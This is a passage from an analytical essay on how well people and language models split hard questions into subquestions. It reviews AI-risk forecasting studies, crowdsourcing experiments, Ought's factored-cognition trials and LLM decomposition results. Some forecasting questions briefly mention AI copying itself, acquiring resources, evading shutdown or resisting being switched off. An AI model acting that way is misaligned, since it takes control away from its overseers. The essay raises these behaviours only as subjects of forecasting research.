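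These people knew their own lives better than anyone else could, yet they missed half of what they cared about when framing their own decisions, so general understanding does not guarantee a good list. The remedy was fairly simple, since they recognised the missing objectives as soon as they saw them. A bounded tool that produced a long list of possible objectives could help people with framing, even if it could not identify which ones mattered to a particular person. But people could recognise only what was on the list, and a standard list for knee patients might well include pain and mobility and leave out kneeling in the garden.

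### When splitting a question helps

Yudkowsky advised people never to multiply probabilities in stages. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, had done so to estimate the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive people frozen after death. Yudkowsky called his estimate an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he saw only one likely route to revival. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he added that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

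A commenter in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post still thought Kaufman had probably underestimated the effect of early success. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3 per cent chance that the freezing would go well and the body would stay frozen. If both happened, perhaps cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival. It is hard to imagine that world properly while estimating some thirty separate probabilities.

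Kaufman defended the method, arguing that someone estimating something large and uncertain has little to go on, and that working through the steps makes them less tempted to overlook what could go wrong. Another commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had used staged estimates all the time. This is only an anecdote, but the tournament's forecasts were checked against events.

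Better evidence comes from research on estimating quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong compared people who estimated a number directly with people who estimated several parts and multiplied them. They expected splitting to help only when the number was both extreme and very uncertain. In two earlier studies that they reanalysed, splitting had improved accuracy on nine problems of this kind but not on six others. They found the same pattern in their own experiments, with 280 people, ten problems and 1,078 estimates. When the number was not both extreme and very uncertain, splitting often made the estimates worse.

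Most people have little idea how many litres of coffee the British drink in a year, and a direct guess could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But they know roughly how many people live in Britain and how much coffee a person drinks in a day, and errors in those two guesses may partly cancel. Someone who already has a good idea of the total, though, gains nothing from multiplying several rough guesses, because each guess adds its own error.

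Carlsmith's question is uncertain, and it is also extreme if the risk is very small. But the coffee drinker has years of experience with the parts, while nobody has seen what happens after AI causes a trillion dollars of damage. Premise 5 is more precise than "Will AI cause a catastrophe?", but people have no more experience to draw on in answering it.

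## Which forecasting questions are worth asking about AI risk

Carlsmith and his critics could argue about which premises to use, but had no way to measure which questions would be more informative. Forecasting tournaments didn't measure this either. They scored people on the accuracy of their answers and left the choice of questions to the organisers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, pointed out that accurate short-term forecasts help prevent a disaster only if they concern events that lead up to it. They wanted tournaments to reward people for good questions as well as good answers.

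The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger and Tetlock work, then tried to measure the quality of questions about AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) started with whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. They looked for earlier events that would change people's answers.

### How the interviews produced 75 questions

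The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance of extinction. Most then described a sequence of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each sign had to be at least 10 per cent likely, and interviewees said how much it would change their estimate. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

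The result is a conditional tree, which starts with today's estimate and splits at the first event into a branch where the event happens and a branch where it doesn't. Each branch can split again at a later event, and every path ends with a new estimate. An event in the tree only has to make disaster more or less likely, whereas Carlsmith's premises all have to be true for the disaster he describes to occur.

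Most of the experts' ideas were too vague to forecast, so the institute's staff rewrote them. One expert worried that it might be possible to make a virus that kills everyone, and that small groups might have the technology to do it. The final question was whether, in 2030, at least 60 per cent of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists would think that someone could create such a pathogen within 70 years, and at least 30 per cent would think it could cost less than $5 million. This question has a clear answer, but it is about the panel's beliefs rather than what is possible.

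The team later asked seven superforecasters about every combination of four of the highest-scoring questions. Their average estimate of the risk was 0.94 per cent. It would rise to about 6 per cent if the panel gave that answer about pathogens and AI also killed more than a million people without an effective response. Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their estimates since an earlier survey. McCaslin and colleagues thought that recent events, or thinking through the scenarios, might explain the increase.

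### Measuring what a question is worth

Suppose you think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and you are considering an indicator that has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, your estimate will rise to 13 per cent, and if it doesn't, your estimate will fall to 3 per cent. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 3 = 5. Your estimate will stay at 5 per cent on average, but you expect to be less uncertain once you know whether the indicator happened.

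The value of information measures how much less uncertain. If C is the indicator and U is the final outcome, then

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *q* is from an old probability *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

With logarithms to base 2, moving from 5 to 13 per cent counts as 0.0688 bits, and moving from 5 to 3 per cent as 0.0070 bits. The value of the indicator is 0.2 × 0.0688 + 0.8 × 0.0070, or about 0.019 bits. Learning for certain whether extinction would happen would give you 0.286 bits on average, so the indicator is worth about 6.8 per cent of the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues mainly reported this percentage because, measured in bits, every question scores low for someone who is already almost certain and has little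 left to learn.

The next table compares this indicator with two others, for a person who starts at 5 per cent.

| Indicator | Chance it happens | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 20% | 13% | 3% | 6.8% |
| Barely relevant | 20% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 0.02% |
| Alarming but very unlikely | 0.1% | 50% | 4.95% | 0.4% |

The first indicator is worth about 300 times as much as the second. It is also worth more than the third, which would be far more frightening but will almost certainly not happen. A question can also be worth nothing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, from a related study, include a forecaster with the alias Eve, who put the risk from AI at 3 per cent. She gave a 15 per cent chance that AI would play a large part in very costly cyberattacks by 2030 and that a cyberattack would kill or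 injure at least a hundred people. If that happened, her estimate would still be 3 per cent.

The measure depends on the chosen final outcome. If that outcome is extinction, a question about whether AI will help dictators stay in power might score close to zero, because people could survive under a dictatorship. The measure can therefore rank subquestions once the framing is set, but it can't show whether extinction was the right outcome to ask about. It also can't reveal a missing branch, since people can only rate the questions they see.

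### Interview questions and popular questions

Eight superforecasters, all of whom thought extinction from AI very unlikely, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions and later about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. The team compared 13 questions from the interviews with 10 of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. In a follow-up survey, seven of the eight forecasters rated most of the popular questions.

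| Question | Source | Average share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050, with a response that experts think has not reduced the danger? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
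| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence? | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Will an AI pass the Turing test set out in a well-known bet before 2030? | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Will AI systems buy goods and services on their own, on a large scale, by 2030? | Interviews | 0.02% |
| A question about language models playing chess | Platforms | 0.00% |

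Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = .10).

With so few raters, one person can change an average a great deal. The question about AI stopping people from voting or travelling scored high mainly because of one forecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5 per cent chance but thought it would raise the risk from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The question scored 25 per cent of the maximum on that forecaster's answer, and an average of about 0.5 per cent on those of the other seven forecasters. Without that one answer, the seven interview questions for 2030 would average about 0.8 per cent instead of 1.2 per cent, still well above the average of about 0.1 per cent for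 the popular 2030 questions.

A bigger problem is that the team shortlisted most of the interview questions because they seemed informative, but chose the platform questions because they were popular. The team also included two interview questions picked at random from those that had done badly in the first round. These scored 0.02 and 0.26 per cent, no better than the best of the popular questions. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from sorting the questions rather than from interviewing experts. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledged that platforms do not try to find informative questions, so it is unsurprising that a deliberate search did better.

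This makes the study weak evidence that choosing good questions takes general understanding. The experts knew more about AI than most platform users, but they also received different instructions and the chance of a reward. To separate these effects, a new study would have to ask ordinary platform users for informative questions, pay them for good ones and sort the results in the same way.

The study contains weak evidence that even people with a lot of relevant knowledge find this hard. Five of the institute's staff and collaborators, who had extensive contact with experts worried about AI, tried to predict which questions those experts would find informative. For 2030, their ratings were strongly negatively correlated with the experts' ratings. The experts ranked one of the two randomly chosen questions, about AI buying goods and services, second. The predictions were better for later dates,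 and only four to six experts rated each question, so this could be noise.

The scores also depend on forecasters' predictions of how they would change their minds. Forecasters often contradicted themselves at first, for example by rating extinction together with a warning sign as more likely than extinction alone. The survey software prompted them to revise such answers, but consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Most ratings date from 2023. After 2030, the institute could ask the same people for new estimates and check whether their views had changed as they predicted.

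Even if the scores are accurate, most are low. For the superforecasters, the best question that resolves by 2030 scored less than 4 per cent of the maximum. Watching well-chosen warning signs over the next few years would improve the risk estimates of people like them only slightly.

### Two groups with different questions

In April and May 2023 the institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs by video. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant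 for 31.

The groups began with median estimates of 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, including extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. They ended at 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. Several of the concerned participants said they had lowered their estimates because governments and the public were starting to take the danger seriously.

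Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement, and the institute collected forecasts on several dozen. The table shows how much some of these questions were worth to the median member of each group, again as a share of the maximum.

| By 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 2.43% | 0.00% |
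| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Most people who have studied the alignment problem carefully accept a theoretical solution | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
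| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| The US economy has grown by at least 4% a year since 2023 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Each group would learn most from finding out that people it already trusted had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought participants took such a change as a sign that new evidence had turned up. But asking whether trusted people will change their minds is less useful as a guide to what to look for, because it doesn't specify what the new evidence would be.

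The question about METR was among the few that mattered to both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that its answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Individuals had better questions of their own. The most informative question was worth 5.3 per cent of the maximum for the median person in the concerned group and 9.5 per cent for the median sceptic, similar to the 6.8 per cent in the worked example.

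Small changes to a question could matter as much as its subject. Both groups thought it was important whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. But a question about whether researchers would publish four examples of this had no value to the median member of either group, partly because some participants expected such examples to be easy to produce.

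The Forecasting Research Institute also asked twice about AI disasters that kill growing numbers of people. With about ten minutes to answer, concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37 per cent for the later risk of catastrophe if such disasters happened. With about an hour and a more carefully worded question, the median was 17 per cent, lower than the median estimate if the disasters did not happen. Replying to a reader, the institute explained that a disaster might frighten governments into acting. If people can't tell in ten minutes whether an event would raise or lower their estimate, their quick rating of how informative it is may not mean much.

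### Values or beliefs

The pattern in the table probably comes mostly from what each group already believed. People learn most from questions about the parts of a problem they are unsure of. Many sceptics doubted that anything could kill everyone on Earth, so a technology that could do so would remove one of their main reasons for optimism. Many in the concerned group already thought a sufficiently advanced AI could do this, but were less sure whether anyone would solve the alignment problem.

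The groups did not clearly differ in what they cared about. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

Still, the disagreement survived eight weeks of sharing evidence and arguments, as one would expect if it came from values. Rosenberg and colleagues suggested another explanation, that the groups trusted different kinds of evidence. People can differ in this way even when they share all their facts and moral values. Sceptics tended to rely on how slowly the world usually changes, and wanted to see AI do something dangerous before they raised their estimates. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments and doubted that history was much of a guide to something so new.

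One concerned participant traced the disagreement to the choice that had divided Carlsmith and Soares, whether to list conditions for disaster, as the sceptics did, or conditions for survival, as the concerned group did. Each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's views omitted one argument on that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics may have understood the other group's arguments better than its framing.

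Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion about public debate. They used several language models to analyse interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast and sort each speaker's premises into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. On existential risk, the speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regarded human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

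By contrast, no forecast would settle the debate about AI companions. One guest said chatbots had made users less lonely, and another accepted the measurements but doubted that a relationship with an artificial partner was the kind of good that mattered. The method may miss some disagreements about values, however, because speakers often leave their values unstated. The models had to infer over 40 per cent of the value premises they recorded.

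Asking about extinction also hides differences in values, because almost everyone wants to avoid it. Values have more influence on which outcome and deadline people choose to ask about. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other disasters, such as a large fall in population or widespread misery, the median estimates were 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Someone who cares about people in 2900 as much as people in 2090 could reasonably prefer this question, on which the two groups largely agree. Their estimates differ more than a hundredfold when the deadline is 2100, which someone deciding what to do this decade might prefer.

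### Questions from language models

The conditional trees method took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models might reduce that work by writing or filtering the questions. Each forecaster spent only a minute sorting each question, but they had already thought about AI risk at length and brought an understanding of the whole problem to the task. A bounded tool looks suited to such short tasks, but a tool given one question at a time would need another source for that understanding.

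Koçak and colleagues come close to having machines find the questions. They used models to find the points on which two speakers contradicted each other, then to separate the basic disagreements from those that would disappear if the basic ones were resolved. They did this for thousands of pairs of arguments, including pairs from speakers who had never met. Koçak and colleagues think this gives an observer much of what an adversarial collaboration would, without months of meetings.

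But the models started from arguments people had already made. In the conditional trees interviews, many experts said the exercise had led them to ideas they would not otherwise have had. Two human coders checked a sample of the premises Koçak's models extracted, but this tested whether the premises matched what the speakers meant, not whether the resulting questions would change anyone's forecast.

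In a different field, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, examined whether language models could help scientists on opposing sides of a dispute by organising information, structuring the debate and proposing experiments. A good experiment, like a good forecasting question, should have an answer that would change somebody's mind. But forecasters also need the event to be reasonably likely, while experimenters can create the conditions they want to test.

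Neither study compared machine-written forecasting questions with human-written ones, so neither shows which would be more informative. The institute's 75 questions would make a good benchmark. Researchers could mix them with questions from a language model, hide where each one came from, and ask a larger group of sceptical and concerned forecasters to rate them all. The researchers would need to apply the same filter to both sets to avoid repeating the main weakness of the comparison with the platforms.

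## What happened when people with little context divided up a task

Researchers have put people in roughly the position of a bounded tool by giving each of them a few seconds or minutes and little view of the whole task. In some experiments the participants had to break the task down themselves, and in others they worked on pieces somebody else had designed. Only the first kind of experiment can show whether people with little context can choose subquestions well.

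### Crowds that plan their own work

On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, people do small online jobs for a few cents each. The requester, who pays for the work, normally decides how to divide it. In *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic* (2012), Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann tried leaving this to the workers. A worker judged whether a job was small enough to do for the price offered. If it was, a worker solved it. If not, a worker divided it into smaller jobs, which went back on the market on the same terms. Other workers then merged the solutions into an answer to the original request.

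Without supervision, the workers only partly succeeded. The results were much better when the requester could watch the plan develop, rewrite parts of it or ask for a new solution. Requesters knew why they wanted the result, while workers could only guess, so this is some evidence that whoever divides up a task needs to see the whole problem. But requesters also added effort and another round of checking, either of which could explain part of the improvement.

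The usual remedy for poor work on such platforms is to have several people do the same job and let others vote on the best version. Voting catches careless mistakes, but it is poor at catching a bad plan when each voter sees only one branch, and adding more such voters doesn't help. They can tell whether the branch's instructions are clear, but not whether another branch already covers the same ground or whether the requester needs this one at all.

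### A taxonomy made in 20-second pieces

Workers with very little context did much better in an experiment reported in *Cascade* (Chilton, Little and colleagues, 2013). They had to sort a collection of items, such as 100 travel tips, into a taxonomy of categories and subcategories. This seems to require an overview, because whether "flights" should be a category depends on what the other tips are about.

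The researchers' first designs failed. In one, workers could improve a shared taxonomy however they liked. Once it had 50 categories, it took too long to read, and workers couldn't tell what most needed doing. In another, workers had to say how categories were related, and they disagreed wildly. Some thought "air travel" was the same as "flying", while others thought it was broader. In a third, workers saw eight to ten tips and had to name categories that fitted at least two of them, so they suggested useless ones such as "good tips".

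In the final design, workers did one of three small jobs. They suggested a category for each of up to eight tips, chose the best of several suggestions for a single tip, or marked which of up to seven categories a tip belonged to. Five people did each job, which took about 20 seconds. Software then built the taxonomy from their answers. It dropped categories with fewer than two tips, removed near-duplicates, and put one category inside another if more than three-quarters of the smaller one's tips also belonged to the larger.

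Chilton and colleagues compared the results with taxonomies that four professional information architects had made from the same tips.

| Subject of the tips | Number of tips | Cascade categories that an expert also used | Expert categories that another expert also used | Errors in the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing your own writing | 22 | 47% | 32% | 2 in 15 categories |
| Working on side projects when tired | 67 | 50% | 70% | 5 in 18 categories |
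| Travel | 100 | 53% | 64% | 10 in 51 categories |

On average, 50 per cent of Cascade's categories matched an expert's, compared with 55 per cent for the experts among themselves. Chilton and colleagues concluded that Cascade reached 80 to 90 per cent of expert quality, which is a little generous. Cascade did better than the experts only on the smallest set, and on the other two its rate of agreement was 71 and 83 per cent of theirs. The comparison also favoured Cascade, because each of its categories could match any of four experts' while an expert's could match only the other three's. Cascade took about six times as much labour as an expert, largely because five people did every job.

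Even so, people who never needed to see the whole collection produced a usable taxonomy of it. Some of the remaining errors came from the software. For example, it placed "commitment" under "prioritizing" because most tips about one were also about the other. A person would have recognised that overlap as a coincidence.

The researchers, however, chose the subquestions, not the workers. They did so after finding that people agree fairly well on whether a tip is about air travel but not on how two abstract categories are related. Choosing them took insight into how people sort things but no special knowledge of travel, and the same three jobs also worked for a set of 100 colours. The workflow was difficult to design, but the next taxonomy then needed little new framing. This fits Simon's point that when a similar problem comes along, its structure is already in place.

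A fixed workflow is less useful when the work reveals something the workflow's designer did not expect. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine studied 22 workers in six online teams that were developing websites. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but they often kept workers from adapting when the project needed a change of plan. A tip about airport security stays the same while people sort the other tips, whereas the parts of a website depend on each other, like the parts of Simon's house. Six case studies can't show how often workflows prevent adaptation, but they suggest that Cascade's success depended on the task as well as its design.

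### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

From September to November 2018, Ought let participants decide almost entirely for themselves how to divide a task. Goldhaber and Evans describe the experiment in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. One easy problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes to work on a problem, making notes in a shared document and writing some code. The next player took over the document and the code for another ten minutes, and so on until somebody found the answer.

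In 48 hours of combined work, the players started 40 problems and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, that player could have solved 32 problems in 48 hours.

The comparison is unfair to the relay, though. The players divided their time among 40 problems, so the average problem got only about 72 minutes, and 15 got fewer than five turns. Ought also said in an interim report that some participants could not have solved the problems under any conditions, which makes it hard to tell how many failures the relay caused. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone.

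The results on individual problems are more informative than the total. On one called Prize Strings, the players built on each other's work and reached the right answer in three turns. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million. The longest chain had 41 players, who made a lot of progress but never solved the problem because one line of the code contained a bug. Nobody could understand the problem and the program well enough in ten minutes to find the bug.

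One player later recalled that on some problems they opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent their whole ten-minute turn reading it. Their best turns began with a well-defined piece of work. In a problem about prime numbers, for example, somebody had noted that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that test without understanding the rest. But finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code.

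The request for a prime test is a good subquestion, and a bounded tool could have answered it. But whoever wrote it understood enough of the problem to know that a prime test would help. This supports the premise that choosing subquestions takes a wider understanding than answering them, although here that meant understanding one mathematical puzzle, which is much less than general understanding.

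Players gradually found ways to help each other. They labelled their notes so the next person knew what to skip, wrote tests for parts of the program, and spent some turns tidying the document instead of adding to it. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts before they stopped trying to make as much progress as possible and began preparing the problem for the next player.

More explanation can sometimes hurt. Goldhaber pointed to an experiment in which people took turns improving a tool and could pass on only limited information. Receiving a predecessor's theory of how the tool worked could make people do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too early. Similarly, a relay player who receives someone's account of the problem may adopt a mistaken framing.

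### Ninety seconds each on a reading test

Ought's software Mosaic came closer to the original idea of factored cognition. A participant saw one question, without the rest of the task, and could answer it or write subquestions for others. In the winter of 2018, groups of seven to ten people used it in seven one-hour sessions, mostly to answer reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. In most sessions each person had about 90 seconds per question.

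A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few. Ought thought that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. Overall, factored cognition seemed to Ought "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and it thought the experiments had probably not yet reached the hardest part.

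This was the most direct test of whether people who see only a fragment of a task can write the next subquestions. It suggests that they can, though slowly, when working on a short text with a known right answer. But the participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations, and met to discuss strategy, so they knew much more about the exercise than any single screen showed them.

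The organisers came to think that a time limit made people frantic, and that it would be better to limit how much text each person could read and write, for instance to 400 characters. To save time, they also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information who answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. Somebody with an overview had to choose those subquestions.

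### Judging one step of an argument

During 2019, Ought moved from asking people to break tasks down to asking them to check work that experts had already broken down. Its best-documented experiment (Ought, 2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert then built the best case for the claim, using subclaims supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

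Each judge saw a single step, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the main claim would follow if all the subclaims were true. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The main analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 arguments, 24 of which were for true claims. In the next table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted.

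| What the judges had to go on | Precision | Recall | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims, with quotations for each | 91% | 42% | 69% |

People who saw only the claim were guessing whether it was true. With the full argument split into steps, the procedure accepted only one false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones. Adding subclaims to quotations raised the share of claims classified correctly only slightly, from 33 of 51 to 34 of 49, and Ought did not think its results showed a real difference between the two.

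These figures are also the most favourable ones. Judges gave very different answers about the same step, so the results depended on how Ought combined them. Ought chose the rule for each row after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80 per cent. The best rule for the full arguments used nearly the lowest estimate for each step. If the median judge had to be at least 75 per cent confident instead, precision fell to 60 per cent and the procedure was right 55 per cent of the time, little better than calling every claim false.

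Under another reasonable rule, the procedure accepted nine false claims. Ought found that in eight of these cases, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the film made political statements, that it criticised Chinese communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Together these sound convincing, but none of them shows that the political statement was what excited the reviewer. The reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history.

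A judge could have spotted this gap by comparing the subclaims closely with the main claim, but it is easy to miss, much as people overlook branches removed from a fault tree. The second expert had read the review and saw the problem, but could reply only with quotations, which could not show that something was missing.

Single steps also lost context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers or immature adults. The review made clear that they were adults, for example by mentioning that one had finished college, but the evidence was scattered throughout it. True claims had the same problem. If a critic shows over two paragraphs that a film is good without ever saying so, no short quotation proves it.

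Ought concluded that judges with little context can tell some good arguments from bad ones, but that the method was brittle. It expected longer chains of smaller steps, written rebuttals and better instructions to help, but had not yet tried them. Smaller steps might help with the critic who never states a verdict. In the argument about the Chinese film, however, an expert who had read everything chose the steps badly. The experiment tested whether people can check a decomposition without seeing the whole, while the people who chose the steps could see it.

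### Can people divide up problems in general?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks these results were predictable. In a deliberately one-sided argument in 2022, he claimed that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly people divide up intellectual work. He was attacking a plan to build trustworthy AI from a huge tree of short-lived assistants, each imitating a person, much like the tree in Ought's thought experiment.

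Wentworth's explanation is that clean ways of splitting a problem are scarce. Production lines and competitive markets depend on good ones, but those took people a long time to find, and finding new ones is hard. In his example, a business owner who needs a contract knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect a better contract if the owner also knew the law. The owner's legal knowledge would make no difference if the two could communicate easily.

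A commenter who had designed complex hardware agreed. On their teams, ten people had to explain things to each other constantly, until each understood much of what the others were doing. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was a different algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip disappeared when somebody realised that the team had slightly misunderstood the customer's requirements. Someone given only the question about the chip could not have discovered that. This is anecdotal, but it is close to what Simon reported about the naval director and is better evidence for premise 2 than the relay is.

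Wentworth also cited the relay. A participant had told him that progress was mostly not cumulative, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth said this basically matched the official account. That account does describe messy documents and repeated effort, but in Prize Strings, the successful relay that Goldhaber and Evans chose as an example, the players built on each other's work. Goldhaber thought the relay showed little about factored cognition, because the failures could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

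Wei Dai, who is sceptical of the tree for other reasons, thought Wentworth was relying too much on human institutions. He argued that most economic explanations of why organisations are inefficient depend on people having different interests, whereas copies of one AI system might all have the same goal. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described housemates who trusted each other completely during the pandemic but spent hours every week negotiating what each could do. Putting a price on risk saved them most of that time, because nobody had known how much an outing was worth to somebody else.

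The relay is only weak evidence on this point. The players were volunteers working on a puzzle with a definite answer, and they had no obvious reason to work against each other. Better motives would not have helped the 41 players who missed the bug, because they were short of time and context.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suspected that the relay players would have done much better if they had agreed on a working method in advance. Teaching a good method to a thousand employees costs a thousand times as much as teaching it to one, but an AI developer could train one model and copy it. Wentworth accepted this argument and said it made testing such methods on people a high priority.

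Cascade is encouraging because a good method let untrained workers do something they had failed at without one. The Mosaic sessions are also weakly encouraging, because their organisers found that people needed to practise together. Neither tested whether a method that works for one kind of task also works for others, and strategy and ethics would need methods that do.

None of the experiments tested identical copies of one person. The relay players differed greatly in skill, did not know each other and could not be sure that earlier players had left the code free of bugs. Copies would at least know how the previous player thinks. The closest human equivalent is a person returning to a project after a week, which is how one player described the relay, and even that person needs good notes. Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that ten minutes would be nearly hopeless for a hard problem,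 because explaining a solution is difficult "even between two copies of me". Copies would also share their blind spots, so a bug that one of them overlooked might get past all the others.

Finally, Shah argued that if every assistant can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of training would approximate an organisation of 2^100 members, which could use strategies that no human organisation could. Wentworth answered that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that a very large tree would tend to pass the most persuasive messages upwards, whether or not they were true. A relay of 41 people provides no evidence for or against either claim.

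Shah and Wentworth's views were closer than their arguments suggest when they imagined working with copies of themselves. Shah thought a group of Shahs would do far better than he could alone, provided they had time to develop a method. Wentworth thought the same of a small team of Wentworths, but expected them to talk freely and refuse to work in a bureaucracy. He also suspected that most people believe a society of their own copies would run unusually well, and that most of them are wrong.

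Wentworth set his opponents a demanding standard. If the tree has to do everything, people or their imitators must be able to split nearly every problem, and a single problem they cannot split could ruin the result. A proposal like Aguirre's requires less, because people can keep the problems that do not divide and delegate the rest. But they then have to recognise which problems do not divide, and the judges who accepted the argument about the Chinese film did not realise that anything was missing.

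## How well language models split questions that are already framed

When people divide up a task and get a poor result, it is hard to tell whether the subquestions or the answers were at fault. With language models, researchers can keep the same answerer, change the decomposer and measure how much the score changes. Some of their results are the best evidence that writing good subquestions does not require general intelligence.

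### Copying the skill into a small model

In *Divide-or-Conquer?* (2024), Wu, Bai and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to break questions into at most three subquestions without answering them. They then trained Vicuna-13B, a much smaller open model, to write the same subquestions. For comparison, they trained another copy of Vicuna to imitate GPT-3.5's answers.

In one problem, a copy-editor called Mark edits 1,000 sentences a week, half for each of two publishers. Publisher A pays 5 cents a sentence, Publisher B pays twice as much, and the question is how much Mark makes in a week. Before training, Vicuna generated subquestions about what each publisher would pay him for 1,000 sentences. Adding those amounts gives 15,000 cents, double the right answer. GPT-3.5's subquestions were how many sentences Mark edits for A, how many he edits for B, and how much B pays per sentence.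 Those lead to 500 × 5 + 500 × 10, or 7,500 cents. After training, Vicuna generated almost exactly the same three subquestions as GPT-3.5.

The table gives scores out of 100 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and DROP, whose questions about short passages often involve counting.

| Decomposer | Answerer | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 |
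| Vicuna, trained | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, untrained | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained | 49.0 | 13.4 |

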